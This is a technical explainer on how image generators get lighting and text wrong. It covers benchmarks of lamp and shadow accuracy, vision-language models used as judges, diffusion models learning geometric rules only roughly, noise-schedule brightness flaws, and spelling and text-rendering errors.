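| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 1.93 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 5.5 |

The scores cover only the best 80% of each model's pictures, to exclude cases where the model misinterpreted the request. With every picture included, Nano Banana Pro's error for switching on the lamp rises from 0.81 to 1.25, but the models' order on that measure stays the same. The overall ranking was also the same for 100 pairs of outdoor photographs taken at night.

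PSNR, an older pixel-based score that developers use for autoencoders, would give a strange result here. It ranks the unlit photograph, returned unchanged, above five of the six models' attempts to switch the lamp on. The unchanged photograph has an SIE of 39.9.

All the models did worse in the parts of the scene that received less light from the lamp, mostly those farthest from it. Küchler and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as light travels and bounces around the room. The measure itself may contribute, because the lamp changes dim regions only slightly, so the same amount of noise makes a larger relative difference there.

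When the models switched the lamp on, they differed most on mirrors and least on the bright highlights the lamp casts on shiny surfaces. FLUX.2 Max switched the lamp off but left the shadows that a staircase had cast in its light. GPT Image 1.5 failed to light a plant right next to the bulb. No model handled a glass cabinet full of glasses correctly, because light passes through and bounces off the glass many times.

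Errors also add up over repeated edits. Nano Banana Pro's SIE was 0.74 when it switched on two lamps in one step and 1.31 when it switched them on one after the other.

To test whether the scores matter to viewers, the researchers asked 19 people to choose between two models' versions of the same edit, collecting 970 judgements. People preferred the version with the lower SIE about 70% of the time. This rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons with the largest SIE gaps. For the smallest gaps, it was 64% for switching on and 49% for switching off, so viewers may not notice the small gap between the two Nano Banana models.

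### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Giroux and colleagues found no progress, while Küchler and colleagues describe the best models as remarkably consistent with real physics. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each group measured.

Only the sphere benchmark can measure progress over time. The six models in the lamp benchmark's main ranking were only a few months apart, so it can show which of them is best but not whether they improved on the models of 2022. "No progress" does not mean poor results, because a model that is only as accurate as one from 2024 can still be close to the physically correct answer.

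The tasks differ too. In the sphere test, the generator has to infer where the light in a room comes from, often with the source out of view. In the lamp test, the source is visible and the generator has to work out its effects. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. The measures also differ, since one reduces each sphere to a single angle and the other covers the pattern of light across the picture. SIE has no natural scale, and nobody has established which value people would notice, so the claim of consistency with physics rests partly on how convincing the pictures look.

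The groups also tested mostly different models. The sphere benchmark doesn't include Nano Banana Pro, FLUX.2 Max or GPT Image 1.5, and the lamp benchmark doesn't include the two winners of the sphere test. Both include Nano Banana 2, a version of Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2 dev, and both rank them in that order, from best to worst. Three models are very few, but the agreement suggests that the tests measure related abilities.

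The most important limit of both is that they test edits to real photographs, where the perspective and shadows are already correct and there is plenty of evidence about the light. A generator that starts from a prompt has to invent the light and then keep every object consistent with it. Good results on edits therefore don't show that the same model would pass Farid's test with three cubes on a pavement.

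The detailed geometric evidence on images generated from prompts comes from models released between 2022 and 2024. The broader error counts given earlier suggest that faulty geometry persists in newer models, but they don't cover the releases of autumn 2026. Researchers could test those releases by repeating Farid's shadow test, which requires little more than a prompt and a ruler.

### Vision-language models as judges of light

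Most benchmarks of physical realism have no real photograph to compare with, so they use vision-language models as judges. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to judge 900 edits to photographs, such as removing an object, which should also remove its shadow and reflection. People mark the regions where the physical effects should appear. GPT-5 then writes four or five yes-or-no questions about those regions, people check the questions, and a vision-language model answers them for each edited picture. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Marking the regions makes the judge less likely to invent evidence, and Pu and colleagues report high agreement with human assessments.

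GPT Image 1.5 ranks first in most PICABench categories, according to Küchler and colleagues, but it tied for last place in their own benchmark. The results differ partly because only four of PICABench's eight categories concern light (its path, reflection, refraction and the effects of light sources), while the others cover such things as whether a cushion deforms or ice melts properly.

Yes-or-no questions also set a lower standard. The answer to "Does the vase cast a shadow on the table?" is yes even if the shadow points 20° in the wrong direction. PICABench mainly tests whether the expected effects are present and plausible, while the lamp benchmark tests whether they have the right strength in the right place. GPT Image 1.5 could therefore add every shadow and still distribute the light badly.

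The lamp benchmark may also overstate GPT Image 1.5's errors. Of the six models, it produced the pictures with the lowest structural similarity to the real photographs, which suggests that it redraws much of the scene. If the edge of a table moves by a few pixels, dividing the new picture by the old one creates false bright and dark lines. These shifts can't fully explain GPT Image 1.5's high SIE, because Qwen-Image-Edit's similarity was almost as low when switching the lamp on, but its SIE was about half as high.

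Küchler and colleagues tested the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, by showing them a real photograph with the lamp on and a generated version, and asking which had the more realistic lighting. When the generated version came from FLUX.2 Max, Gemini chose the real photograph only 24.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 28.0%. Random guessing would have given about 50%. The judges therefore favored FLUX.2 Max's pictures for something other than physical accuracy, perhaps their exposure. By this test, FLUX.2 Max would be the best of the six models, though it ranked fourth in the measurements.

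Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, tested whether training makes models better at judging images. They rendered 500 scenes correctly and then with each of ten kinds of error, such as a missing shadow or a reflection at the wrong angle, making 5,500 pictures in all. They trained three small open models to detect and name the errors. One of them, LLaVA, scored 64.0% at naming errors in new scenes, on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. People scored 82%.

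In an early trial, LLaVA recognised every missing shadow but correctly named only 12% of the shadows that pointed in the wrong direction. It never correctly named a mismatch between an object's shading and its shadow. Some of these failures came from confusing two similar labels, since in the main test LLaVA flagged nearly all the faulty pictures as wrong in some way. But when Esfahani and colleagues produced the same kinds of error by a different method, its score for naming them fell from 64.0% to 40.8%. LLaVA had evidently learned to recognise traces of how the researchers made the errors, and a picture from an image generator wouldn't contain those traces.

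## Why generators learn the rules of light only roughly

Generators usually get the rough direction of the light right but the exact angle wrong. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in small diffusion models trained on simple drawings. The researchers made the drawings themselves, so they could measure every shadow and control the training data.

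### A sun, a pole and a shadow

Each drawing is 32 by 32 pixels and shows a sun, an upright pole and the pole's shadow. The centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on one straight line. Call the sun's sideways distance from the pole l₁, its height above the top of the pole h₁, the height of the pole h₂ and the length of the shadow l₂. The line forms two triangles of the same shape, one above the other, which gives

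l₁h₂ = l₂h₁

Suppose the sun is 12 pixels to the side of an 8-pixel pole and 6 pixels above its top. The shadow must then be 12 × 8 / 6 = 16 pixels long. A 13-pixel shadow pointing away from the sun follows what Han and colleagues call the coarse rule, that sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, but breaks the fine rule about length.

The training drawings followed an even simpler rule than the formula. The sun was always twice as high as the pole, which makes h₁ equal to h₂, so the network only had to make the shadow as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole.

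The researchers trained a U-Net with attention layers on 4,000 of these drawings and generated 2,000 new ones. Software then found the sun, pole and shadow by colour and measured them. It rejected 30% of the drawings because something was missing. Only one drawing had the sun and shadow on the same side. The lengths were less accurate. A straight-line fit of l₁h₂ against l₂h₁ had an R² of 0.85, compared with almost 1 for the training drawings.

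Three other tasks, with 2,000 training drawings each, gave similar results:

| Drawing | Coarse rule | Drawings that broke it | Fine rule | R² | R² with classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | 1 | l₁h₂ = l₂h₁ | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Two rectangles at different distances | The nearer one is longer | 0 | Lengths match the distances exactly | 0.83 | 0.85 |
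| Two touching circles | The circles differ in size | 0 | One radius is √2 times the other | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Two squares | The upper one is smaller | 0 | The lower one is 1.5 times as wide | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Han and colleagues point out that a model can break a coarse rule only by drawing something unlike anything in its training set. But a shadow that is slightly too short still looks much like the training drawings.

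Only ten of the sun drawings came within 1% of the exact ratio, but 1% of a 10-pixel shadow is a tenth of a pixel, so R² is a fairer measure. The model did worst on the circles, even though they touch each other, so the distance between two features can't be the only difficulty.

### What didn't help

Longer training helped only at first. R² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the drawings to 0.85 after 400, then stayed about the same up to 4,000. Using 20,000 or 40,000 drawings, or doubling their width and height to 64 pixels, made almost no difference. Two kinds of transformer, each tested with 33 and 130 million parameters, were not clearly better than the 14-million-parameter U-Net, and one of the smaller ones was slightly worse. However, the researchers kept the training settings the same, and the transformers might have needed different ones.

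These results rule out several explanations, at least for the drawings. Every training example followed the rule. The models worked directly in pixels, so no autoencoder could have lost the detail. They were trained without captions, and nobody had tuned them on human preferences. Large generators may have all of these problems, but a model can fail to learn the fine rule without any of them.

One likely reason is that the training error barely depends on the shadow's exact length. If the shadow is one pixel thick, the three pixels missing from the 13-pixel shadow are 0.3% of the drawing. Putting the shadow on the correct side already removes most of the error the network can remove there. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

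They tried to correct the drawings during generation with classifier guidance, in which a second network estimates whether the noisy drawing follows the fine rule and the sampler nudges each step towards a higher score. The guidance described earlier needs no second network. R² improved in all four tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.10.

The classifiers were poor at sorting drawings into three groups, one that followed the fine rule and two that broke it in different ways. They were right 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Classifiers trained on finished drawings, without noise, reached 60% to 80%, and using them to discard bad drawings worked about as well as guidance. Both methods require someone to know the rule and produce examples that break it, which is easy for one pole but much harder for a busy street.

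### What the theorem covers

Han and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of diffusion model can't learn a rule of this type exactly. In their mathematical model, a picture consists of separate patches. One patch contains a fixed pattern at strength ζ, and another contains a different pattern at strength 1 − ζ, so if the first strength is 0.3, the second must be 0.7.

The denoiser in the theorem has two layers, and each patch has its own set of neurons, which receive only that patch. Under some further conditions, including that each patch contains many more numbers than it has neurons, training always leaves some error in the sum of the two strengths. The researchers show that in the simplest version, with a single linear neuron per patch, the sum is wrong on average and also varies too much.

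Each patch has its own random noise. For example, if the noise makes the first pattern look like 0.4 instead of 0.3, nothing makes the other neurons lower their estimate from 0.7 to 0.6, so the total becomes 1.1 instead of 1.

Han and colleagues' formula for the ideal denoiser follows the rule exactly, and a network that met the training objective perfectly would match that formula. The objective is therefore not the cause of the failure, although Han and colleagues blame it and describe it as incompatible with following the rule. The failure comes from a network that can't compare the two patches. This makes the theorem close to the patch mosaic theory, which also limits each part of the picture to nearby information.

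The theorem's assumptions don't fit large generators, because attention connects their patches. They don't fit the U-Net that drew the suns and poles either. The evidence that attention doesn't guarantee an exact rule comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

The researchers found similar mistakes in large models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev gave buildings shadows that pointed the wrong way or simply mirrored the building. For a wider comparison that included SDXL and DALL·E 3, the researchers made five pictures per prompt and picked out unreasonable ones, so the examples don't show how often the models make such mistakes.

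FID, the usual quality score, can miss broken rules completely because it compares only the averages of certain features and how much they vary, separately and together. In a two-feature example from Han and colleagues, the real data form two round clusters, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the generated data form one stretched cloud around (0, 0). The averages and variation are identical, so FID is a perfect 0, even though the features are related in different ways.

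### Pictures that are never really dark

The cause of a separate lighting error is much better understood. Up to version 2.1, Stable Diffusion gave almost every picture medium brightness, even when the prompt was "Solid black color". *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the noise schedule, which sets how much noise the training pictures receive at each step.

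At the last step, only noise should remain. In Stable Diffusion, some of the picture was still there:

x_T = 0.068 · x₀ + 0.998 · ε

In any one cell of the latent, the noise is about 15 times as strong as the picture. But averaging over many cells cancels most of the noise and preserves the picture's average. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 4,096 cells in each channel, so the noise's average is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size. If a very bright picture has an average of 1 in some channel, 0.068 of that remains in the noisy latent, over four times the size of the noise's average.

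The network therefore learned to work out the overall brightness from its noisiest input. A user's picture starts from pure noise with an average close to 0, which corresponds to medium brightness for this network. Many samplers worsened the problem by skipping the last training step. With ten steps, a common method started at step 901 of 1,000, where the training pictures had contained even more of the original than at step 1,000.

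Lin and colleagues made four changes. They rescaled the schedule so that the weight of the picture falls to exactly 0, and they made the sampler start at that step. Predicting the noise would be trivial there, because the input contains nothing else, so they trained the network to predict a mixture instead:

v = √ᾱₜ · ε − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · x₀

When ᾱₜ is 0, v is the picture with its sign reversed. The last change reduced the spread of the numbers after guidance, because guidance otherwise overexposed the pictures.

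The researchers applied these changes to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained it for another 50,000 steps. The model could then draw plain black and plain white backgrounds. Its FID was 21.66, compared with 22.96 for a copy given the same extra training without the changes.

An earlier workaround, offset noise, adds the same random amount to every cell in a channel during training. The average of the noisy input is then a poor guide to the picture's brightness, so the network learns to ignore it. The network can then generate very dark and very bright pictures, but Lin and colleagues warn that the brightness of these pictures may not match the training data.

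SDXL needed the correction too. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports that, in pictures of 832 by 1,216 pixels, the noise had to be somewhere between 136 and 317 times as strong as the picture to hide its average brightness, far above Stable Diffusion's 15. The averaging argument gives a similar answer. A picture of that size has 15,808 cells per channel, and the square root of 15,808 is about 126, so the leaked average drops below the average of the noise once the noise is more than about 126 times as strong as the picture.

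Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 don't need this correction, because their straight-line mix of picture and noise is pure noise at t = 1. Models built on SDXL or earlier versions still need it unless their developers have applied it. A purely autoregressive generator has no noise schedule, so the problem can't arise. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed enough about their models to tell whether those models could have the problem.

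The flaw can make a night scene look like an overcast afternoon because it affects overall brightness, but it can't make a shadow fall in the wrong direction.

### Attractive pictures and frontal photographs

Giroux and colleagues suggested that training for attractive pictures might explain why lighting hasn't improved. But the models trained on suns and poles used no human ratings, and they still didn't learn the precise rule. Training for attractiveness therefore isn't needed to explain why lighting was inaccurate in the first place.

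Several image generators place light too close to the front, possibly because few of the photographs they were trained on are lit from the side. In the sphere benchmark, the light on the spheres these models generated, including those by Nano Banana 2, followed the real light quite well up to about 30° to either side, but hardly moved any further when the real light did. FLUX.1 Fill and Z-Image Turbo, the two most accurate models, showed this pattern much less.

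Uncertainty might also have the same effect. A denoiser trained on squared error predicts an average of the possibilities. If the light could be at 40° or 80°, the average is 60°. Later steps sharpen the picture, but they start from that average. The benchmark doesn't separate the two causes. In the drawings, the shadow lengths were wrong even though the sun appeared on both sides of the pole, so unbalanced data can't be the whole explanation.

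### Depth and light inside the network

Computer graphics software keeps a list of objects and lamps and calculates each shadow from their positions. Image generators have no such list, but researchers have found that their networks contain a good deal of information about the scene, which suggests that they do more than imitate what shadows look like.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents depth internally, even though its training data included no depth information. They used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to predict a property from the numbers inside a network. A probe can compute very little itself, so if it succeeds, the network must already contain the property in an accessible form.

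The probes predicted how far away each part of the picture was, with an error of 0.47 at the last step. Probes on an untrained copy of the network did no better than 0.95. Most of the depth information was present by the fifth of fifteen steps, when a person could barely make out anything in the picture. A standard depth program could detect depth only from about step 11. The probes were scored against that same program's estimates for the finished pictures. The researchers had removed corrupted images beforehand.

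They also tested whether the network used this information by editing its internal numbers during the first five steps so that the probe placed the main object 90 to 120 pixels away. They left the prompt and the starting noise unchanged. The object in the finished picture usually moved too. Its median overlap with the intended position was 0.69 with the edit and 0.46 without it, where 1 is a perfect match.

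Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, included lighting. They put real photographs through Stable Diffusion, marked two regions in each, and trained linear probes to answer yes-or-no questions about them. These are some of the results, as AUC in percentages:

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | OpenCLIP |
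|---|---|---|
| Is one farther away than the other? | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Are they on the same flat surface? | 96.3% | 92.3% |
| Is this the shadow of that object? | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| Are they on perpendicular surfaces? | 86.0% | 71.8% |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6% | 78.7% |

The shadow result is less impressive than it looks, because position alone could give the answer in many cases. A shadow usually touches the object that casts it, and the wrong answers were shadows of other objects in the same photograph. OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to captions and can't draw, did almost as well. The question also resembles the coarse rule in the drawings, since a network could match every shadow to its object without any information about how long the shadow should be.

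Other generators contain similar information. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) found that a GAN encodes depth, shading and the direction each surface faces. *Generative Models* (2023) recovered such properties from almost every generator it tested by adding a small set of trainable weights, and results tended to be better with better generators.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, in which Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a little extra training so that it could answer questions about a photograph by drawing a colour-coded map. Its depth maps were slightly better than those of Depth Anything 3, a specialist program (0.929 against 0.918, where 1 is best). Its maps of surface direction had an average error of 18.9°, compared with 19.6° for the best specialist. The extra training included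 rendered scenes with known geometry, so the model may have learned some of the geometry then, although Gabeur and colleagues argue that the training mostly taught it how to present what it had already learned.

Even an excellent result of this kind is too rough for exact shading. Under the shading formula given earlier, a surface turned 60° from the light should have a brightness of 70. A program that misjudged the angle by 19° could calculate a brightness as low as 39 or as high as 95.

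The reported tests don't include lighting, but a different project builds on what an image generator has already learned about how light behaves indoors. *Spatiotemporally Consistent Indoor Lighting Estimation with Diffusion Priors* (2025) trains the generator to paint chrome balls at several places in a room, then uses their reflections to estimate the light at each place.

Generators do build a rough scene, so the lack of an explicit one matters less than it first seems, but they may be unable to use it precisely. Chen and colleagues found that editing the network in later steps no longer moved the object effectively, so the layout settles early, while the picture is still very noisy. Kamb and Ganguli found that later steps depend mostly on nearby pixels. If the same is true of shadows, a generator would choose the correct side for a shadow early but set its exact length later, when the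 sun has little influence. This would produce the pattern that Han and colleagues found, but nobody has tested this explanation on their drawings.

### Training on rendered light

If a model can't learn exact lighting from ordinary photographs, developers can train it on pictures in which they know where every lamp is. *LightLab* (2025) uses this approach in a tool that dims, brightens or recolours the lamps in a photograph. Its developers trained a diffusion model on a small number of real photographs, taken in pairs, and a much larger number of rendered images.

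LightLab relies on the fact that light adds up. Suppose a spot on the wall measures 30 with the lamp off and 80 with it on. The lamp contributes 50, so the spot would measure 55 at half strength and 130 at double strength. One pair of photos, with the lamp off and on, can therefore supply correct examples for any setting of the lamp. The calculation requires raw camera data, because ordinary image files don't store brightness in proportion to the light. People preferred LightLab's results to those of earlier methods.

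Collections of rendered images can separate the light from each lamp in a room. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes one with over 12,000 interiors. It also describes Light100K, which pairs real photographs taken in poor light with artificially brightened versions. A model trained on Light100K mainly learns to brighten the whole picture, which does little to help it learn where shadows fall.

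Rendered pictures have their own weaknesses as training data. *LightCrafter* (2026) compares three versions of a model that changes the lighting in videos. The version trained only on rendered scenes handled real leaves and other thin shapes poorly, and sometimes invented details. The version trained only on real scenes produced realistic pictures but gave poor control of the light. The version trained on both did best.

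A model can also learn patterns specific to the rendering software instead of the physics. Esfahani and colleagues trained LLaVA to judge rendered scenes, and its score fell from 64.0% to 52.4% when only the objects, materials and lights were new. A generator trained on rooms from a single renderer could have the same problem.

Another approach is to give the generator the information about the 3D scene that it lacks. *GeRM* (2026) uses a set of maps from graphics software, called a G-buffer, which record properties of every visible surface. The generator makes the picture look like a photograph, and a user can change the lighting by editing the relevant map. But someone has to build the 3D scene first, which is work that most people hope to avoid by typing a prompt.

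## Text in images: wrong letters and meaningless words

One wrong letter or digit can change a street name or a price, while a shadow that is three pixels too short still looks like a shadow. Errors in text are also easy to notice, because most people read signs automatically.

Generators get text wrong in three ways. They misspell requested words, such as "stomach" on a clinic's door. When the prompt doesn't specify the text on a newspaper or blackboard, they cover it with letters that form no words. And a generator that draws short signs perfectly may still drop lines, repeat phrases or blur the print on a full page. Misspellings often start in the text encoder, while meaningless background text depends more on how the denoiser coordinates neighbouring letters.

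### How a word loses its letters

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign with the word "stomach" on it. The text encoder has a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words, and a common word usually has its own entry. The encoder then receives a single number for "stomach" instead of its letters, and uses that number to look up a vector. A rare word is split into several pieces, and the encoder receives a number for each piece, again without the letters.

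The denoiser has to draw seven letters in the right order from that vector. It can do this if the vector happens to record the spelling. Otherwise, the word must have appeared in the training pictures often enough for the denoiser to learn a direct link between the vector and the letter shapes. It has to learn that link separately for every token.

In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) measured how much information about spelling the vectors contain. They left several text encoders unchanged, trained the rest of each language model to spell out words letter by letter, and tested it on new words. One of the models, T5, receives word pieces. Google used its largest encoder, T5-XXL, in Imagen. Another, ByT5, receives individual bytes, and each English letter is one byte. They also tested PaLM, a much larger language model that receives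 word pieces, by giving it 20 examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of English words spelled correctly.

| How common the words are | T5, smallest | T5-XXL | ByT5, smallest | ByT5-XXL | PaLM, 540 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 14 | 66 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| Top 1–10% | 29 | 69 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Top 10–20% | 35 | 73 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Top 20–30% | 32 | 68 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
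| Bottom 50% | 29 | 65 | 97 | 98 | 99 |

The smallest T5 did worst on the most common words, because 87% of them are single tokens in its vocabulary. Further training of the whole T5-XXL model raised its score on rare words from 65% to 90%, because their pieces also appear in other words, but raised its score on the most common words only from 66% to 68%.

PaLM learned to spell almost perfectly without receiving individual letters as input. A version with 62 billion parameters did almost as well, spelling 97% to 99% of the words correctly, but one with 8 billion spelled only 62% to 84% correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that PaLM learned spelling from pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists and typing errors on the web, though they didn't test this.

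### Giving the generator letters

Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators that differed only in the text encoder. Two used T5, two used ByT5, and one combined T5-XXL with a small ByT5. Each generator made four pictures of a sign for each of 500 words. The researchers checked the spelling with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in pictures.

The best accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The lower figures appear to come from a version of Imagen that had trained 6.6 times as long as the new models. The gain over the otherwise identical T5 generators was more than 25 points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. The true gain may be larger, because the OCR misread some correct spellings as errors. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, such misreadings made up 34% of the supposed errors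 from the larger ByT5 generator, compared with 9% for T5-XXL.

Some mistakes occurred only with T5, such as the similar-sounding "Torondo" for "Toronto" and "fighted" for "fought". In a test of 23 irregular verbs, the T5 generators wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of pictures, while the generators with letter-level encoders never did. T5's vectors evidently record that "fought" is a past tense more reliably than they record its letters.

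Other mistakes, such as dropped, doubled, merged or misshapen letters, occurred with every encoder. Liu and colleagues attribute these to the part of the generator that draws the picture. The T5 generators got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four pictures, while the ByT5 generators never did. A user can run a rough version of this test by generating a word several times. The same misspelling every time suggests that the spelling never reached the denoiser, while a different mistake each time suggests that it did.

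People judged that the T5-XXL generator followed varied prompts better than the ByT5-only generator 60% of the time. The combined encoder removed most of that gap while adding only 4.8% to the encoder's size.

These results date from 2022. Some later generators have spelled much better even though their text encoders don't receive individual letters, so this kind of encoder makes spelling harder to learn but doesn't prevent it. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 still use T5-XXL as one of their text encoders, yet FLUX.1 dev succeeded on 64% of the short-text prompts in the tests by Hayes and colleagues. FLUX.1 also has a larger denoiser and a more detailed latent than the 2022 models.

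### Real letters in invalid combinations

A newspaper in the background of an AI-generated image can be full of well-drawn letters that form no words. Lu, Wang and colleagues studied this error in small diffusion models that had no prompt or text encoder (*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, 2025).

Each training picture contained two rows of two handwritten digits, and both rows had the same sum. For example, 2 and 9 could appear above 7 and 4. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 follow this rule. The researchers held out 200 of these and trained both a U-Net with attention and a transformer on pictures of the other 470.

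Both networks soon drew clear digits, but most of their early combinations broke the rule. By the end, about 90% of the transformer's pictures were valid, compared with 20.6% of the U-Net's. Less than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed a valid combination that was not in the training set. Four digits chosen at random would form one of these combinations 2% of the time, so there is no sign that either network had learned to add, and the transformer had mostly memorised which digits go together.

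A second, harder rule was that the row of brackets in each picture had to contain an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. With eight brackets, a U-Net memorised many of the training pictures but still broke the rule in a quarter of its output. With sixteen, it followed the rule half the time, the same rate as random brackets.

A shorter row shows why such a rule is difficult. If a row has three symbols, each +1 or −1, and their product must be +1, the valid rows are + + +, + − −, − + − and − − +. Any two positions contain all four combinations of signs equally often, so knowing one symbol doesn't help predict another, although any two together determine the third. A network therefore can't learn the rule from simple links between pairs of symbols, because there are none.

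Lu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple two-layer network in which every output can depend on every input. If the weights start out very small and no pair of symbols is related, early training strengthens the link between each symbol's output and its own input much faster than the links to other symbols. Once only the first kind of link remains, nothing in training restores the others. Unlike the network in the theorem by Han and colleagues, this one is able to compare distant patches, but training doesn't teach it to.

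The four digits fit this theory only approximately, although the researchers describe every pair as unrelated. If the top two digits were independent, they would both be zero in about 4.5 of every 670 pictures. They are actually both zero in only one, because the bottom two digits can match them only if both are also zero. The network therefore had some clues from pairs of digits but still didn't learn the rule.

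Other rules were easier to learn. When every left bracket had to have a matching right bracket after it, the U-Net learned to draw valid rows, including new ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the strong relationships between brackets in such rows. English spelling also has strong patterns between pairs of letters, such as a "u" after a "q", so it should be easier to learn than the rule about even numbers. In another experiment, a model trained on pictures of 1,000 common English words first drew blurs, then real letters in nonsensical orders, and finally copies of the training words. A model trained on 1,000 Chinese characters went through the same stages, including one in which it assembled real components into characters that don't exist.

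### Measuring local dependence

Lu and colleagues call this tendency local generation bias, and they measure it with the local dependency ratio (LDR). They choose a region R, such as the top-left digit, and calculate how strongly the network's output there responds to each pixel of its input. The LDR is the share of that response that comes from pixels inside the region:

LDR = average of ( Σᵢ∈R Σⱼ∈R gᵢⱼ² ) / ( Σᵢ∈R Σⱼ gᵢⱼ² )

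Here gᵢⱼ is the change in the output at pixel i for a small change in input pixel j. The upper sum covers only the input pixels in the region, and the lower sum the whole picture. If the squared responses add up to 9 inside the region and 3 outside, the LDR is 9/12, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the rest of the picture has no effect. If every input pixel mattered equally, the LDR for one of the four digits would be 0.25.

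The U-Net's LDR stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's LDR also started high but fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, just as its share of valid pictures rose. This supports the idea that the digits don't match because the network draws them separately. But a high LDR isn't a fault in itself, since most of the information a network needs to remove noise from a digit is in that digit's own pixels.

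The researchers also estimated the ratio for two large models given the prompt "A blackboard with formulas". For FLUX.1 dev, it was 0.93 at the start of generation and about 0.8 in later steps. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 0.97 to 0.45, and the researchers say they don't know why it ended so low. These estimates are weaker evidence than those from the small models because the researchers report no comparison with prompts for pictures without text, and their published formula includes a scaling factor that appears to inflate the estimates.

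### From four digits to a shop sign

The small models most resemble a large generator when the prompt doesn't specify the text. Lu and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev, given the prompt "A newspaper reporting news", both drew text that looked like print but made no sense. The prompt doesn't supply the words, so the letters can form sensible text only if the denoiser coordinates them itself. If each part of the page depends mostly on its own surroundings, as in Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics, the result is likely to be real letters in meaningless sequences.

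A requested word is different, because every part of the sign can use the same prompt. If the text vectors record the spelling, the denoiser doesn't need to guess each letter from the previous one, but it still has to put each letter in the right place. If it draws one letter of the word in two neighbouring regions, or in neither, the word ends up with a doubled or missing letter. When the researchers asked for a paper with a line adapted from *Hamlet*, the text in one of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures began "To be or nott to be". Poor coordination between regions could explain such errors, which Liu and colleagues found with every text encoder, but neither experiment tests this directly.

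The small models can't show how often large ones make mistakes, or that diffusion models can never learn a rule about text. They learned from a few hundred or a few thousand combinations, while a large generator's training pictures repeat common words in many fonts and settings. As with the drawings of suns and poles, though, their images broke a rule that every training picture followed.

### Why long passages break down

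Even a very accurate generator will make mistakes on a long enough page. If it draws each character correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, a ten-letter word is correct 99% of the time. A 500-character sign is entirely correct 61% of the time, and a 2,400-character page is entirely correct 9% of the time.

Longer text also leaves less room for each character. A passage of 512 words has about 3,000 characters. A transformer typically processes a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 4,096 patches, so each character gets little more than one patch, even if the text fills the whole picture. The compression that smudges small faces also smudges small print.

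Hong and Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, asked several generators to reproduce 500 Wikipedia passages of 64 to 512 words as plain black text on a white page. They used OCR to read each picture and calculated the character error rate:

CER = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the requested text

The word error rate (WER) counts whole words instead. "Stoping" for "stopping" has one missing letter out of eight, so its CER is 0.125, but the only word is wrong, so its WER is 1. These are the averages over all lengths:

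| Model | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| GPT Image 1.5, medium quality | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| GPT Image 1.5, low quality | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Nano Banana | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 1.35 | 1.45 |

FLUX.2 Pro's rates exceed 1 because it often continued the passage with its own text. GPT Image 1.5 at low quality sometimes blurred the page or let lines run off the edge, and Qwen-Image sometimes drew something unrelated. An encoder that supplied every letter wouldn't prevent these failures, because they aren't spelling mistakes. SDXL often failed even at 64 words.

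Scattered character errors can explain why GPT Image 2 has a high word error rate despite its low character error rate. If 5% of characters are wrong at random, about a quarter of six-letter words contain at least one error. The source text may also add to the error count. Hong and Zhou used WikiText, which puts spaces around punctuation marks, so a generator that removes these spaces may have its correct spacing counted as an error.

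### Remedies and the causes they address

Letter-level encoders supply the spelling but not the layout. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a benchmark for pictures full of text, describes several systems that also supply letter shapes or positions. GlyphControl guides the denoiser with a picture of the requested words in an ordinary font, so the denoiser doesn't have to work out the spelling or letter order. TextDiffuser first predicts where each character should go, and TextDiffuser-2 uses a language model to plan the positions. However, planning mistakes carry over into the picture, and planning doesn't guarantee that the denoiser can draw the text. TextDiffuser-2 did as badly as SDXL on Hong and Zhou's shortest passages.

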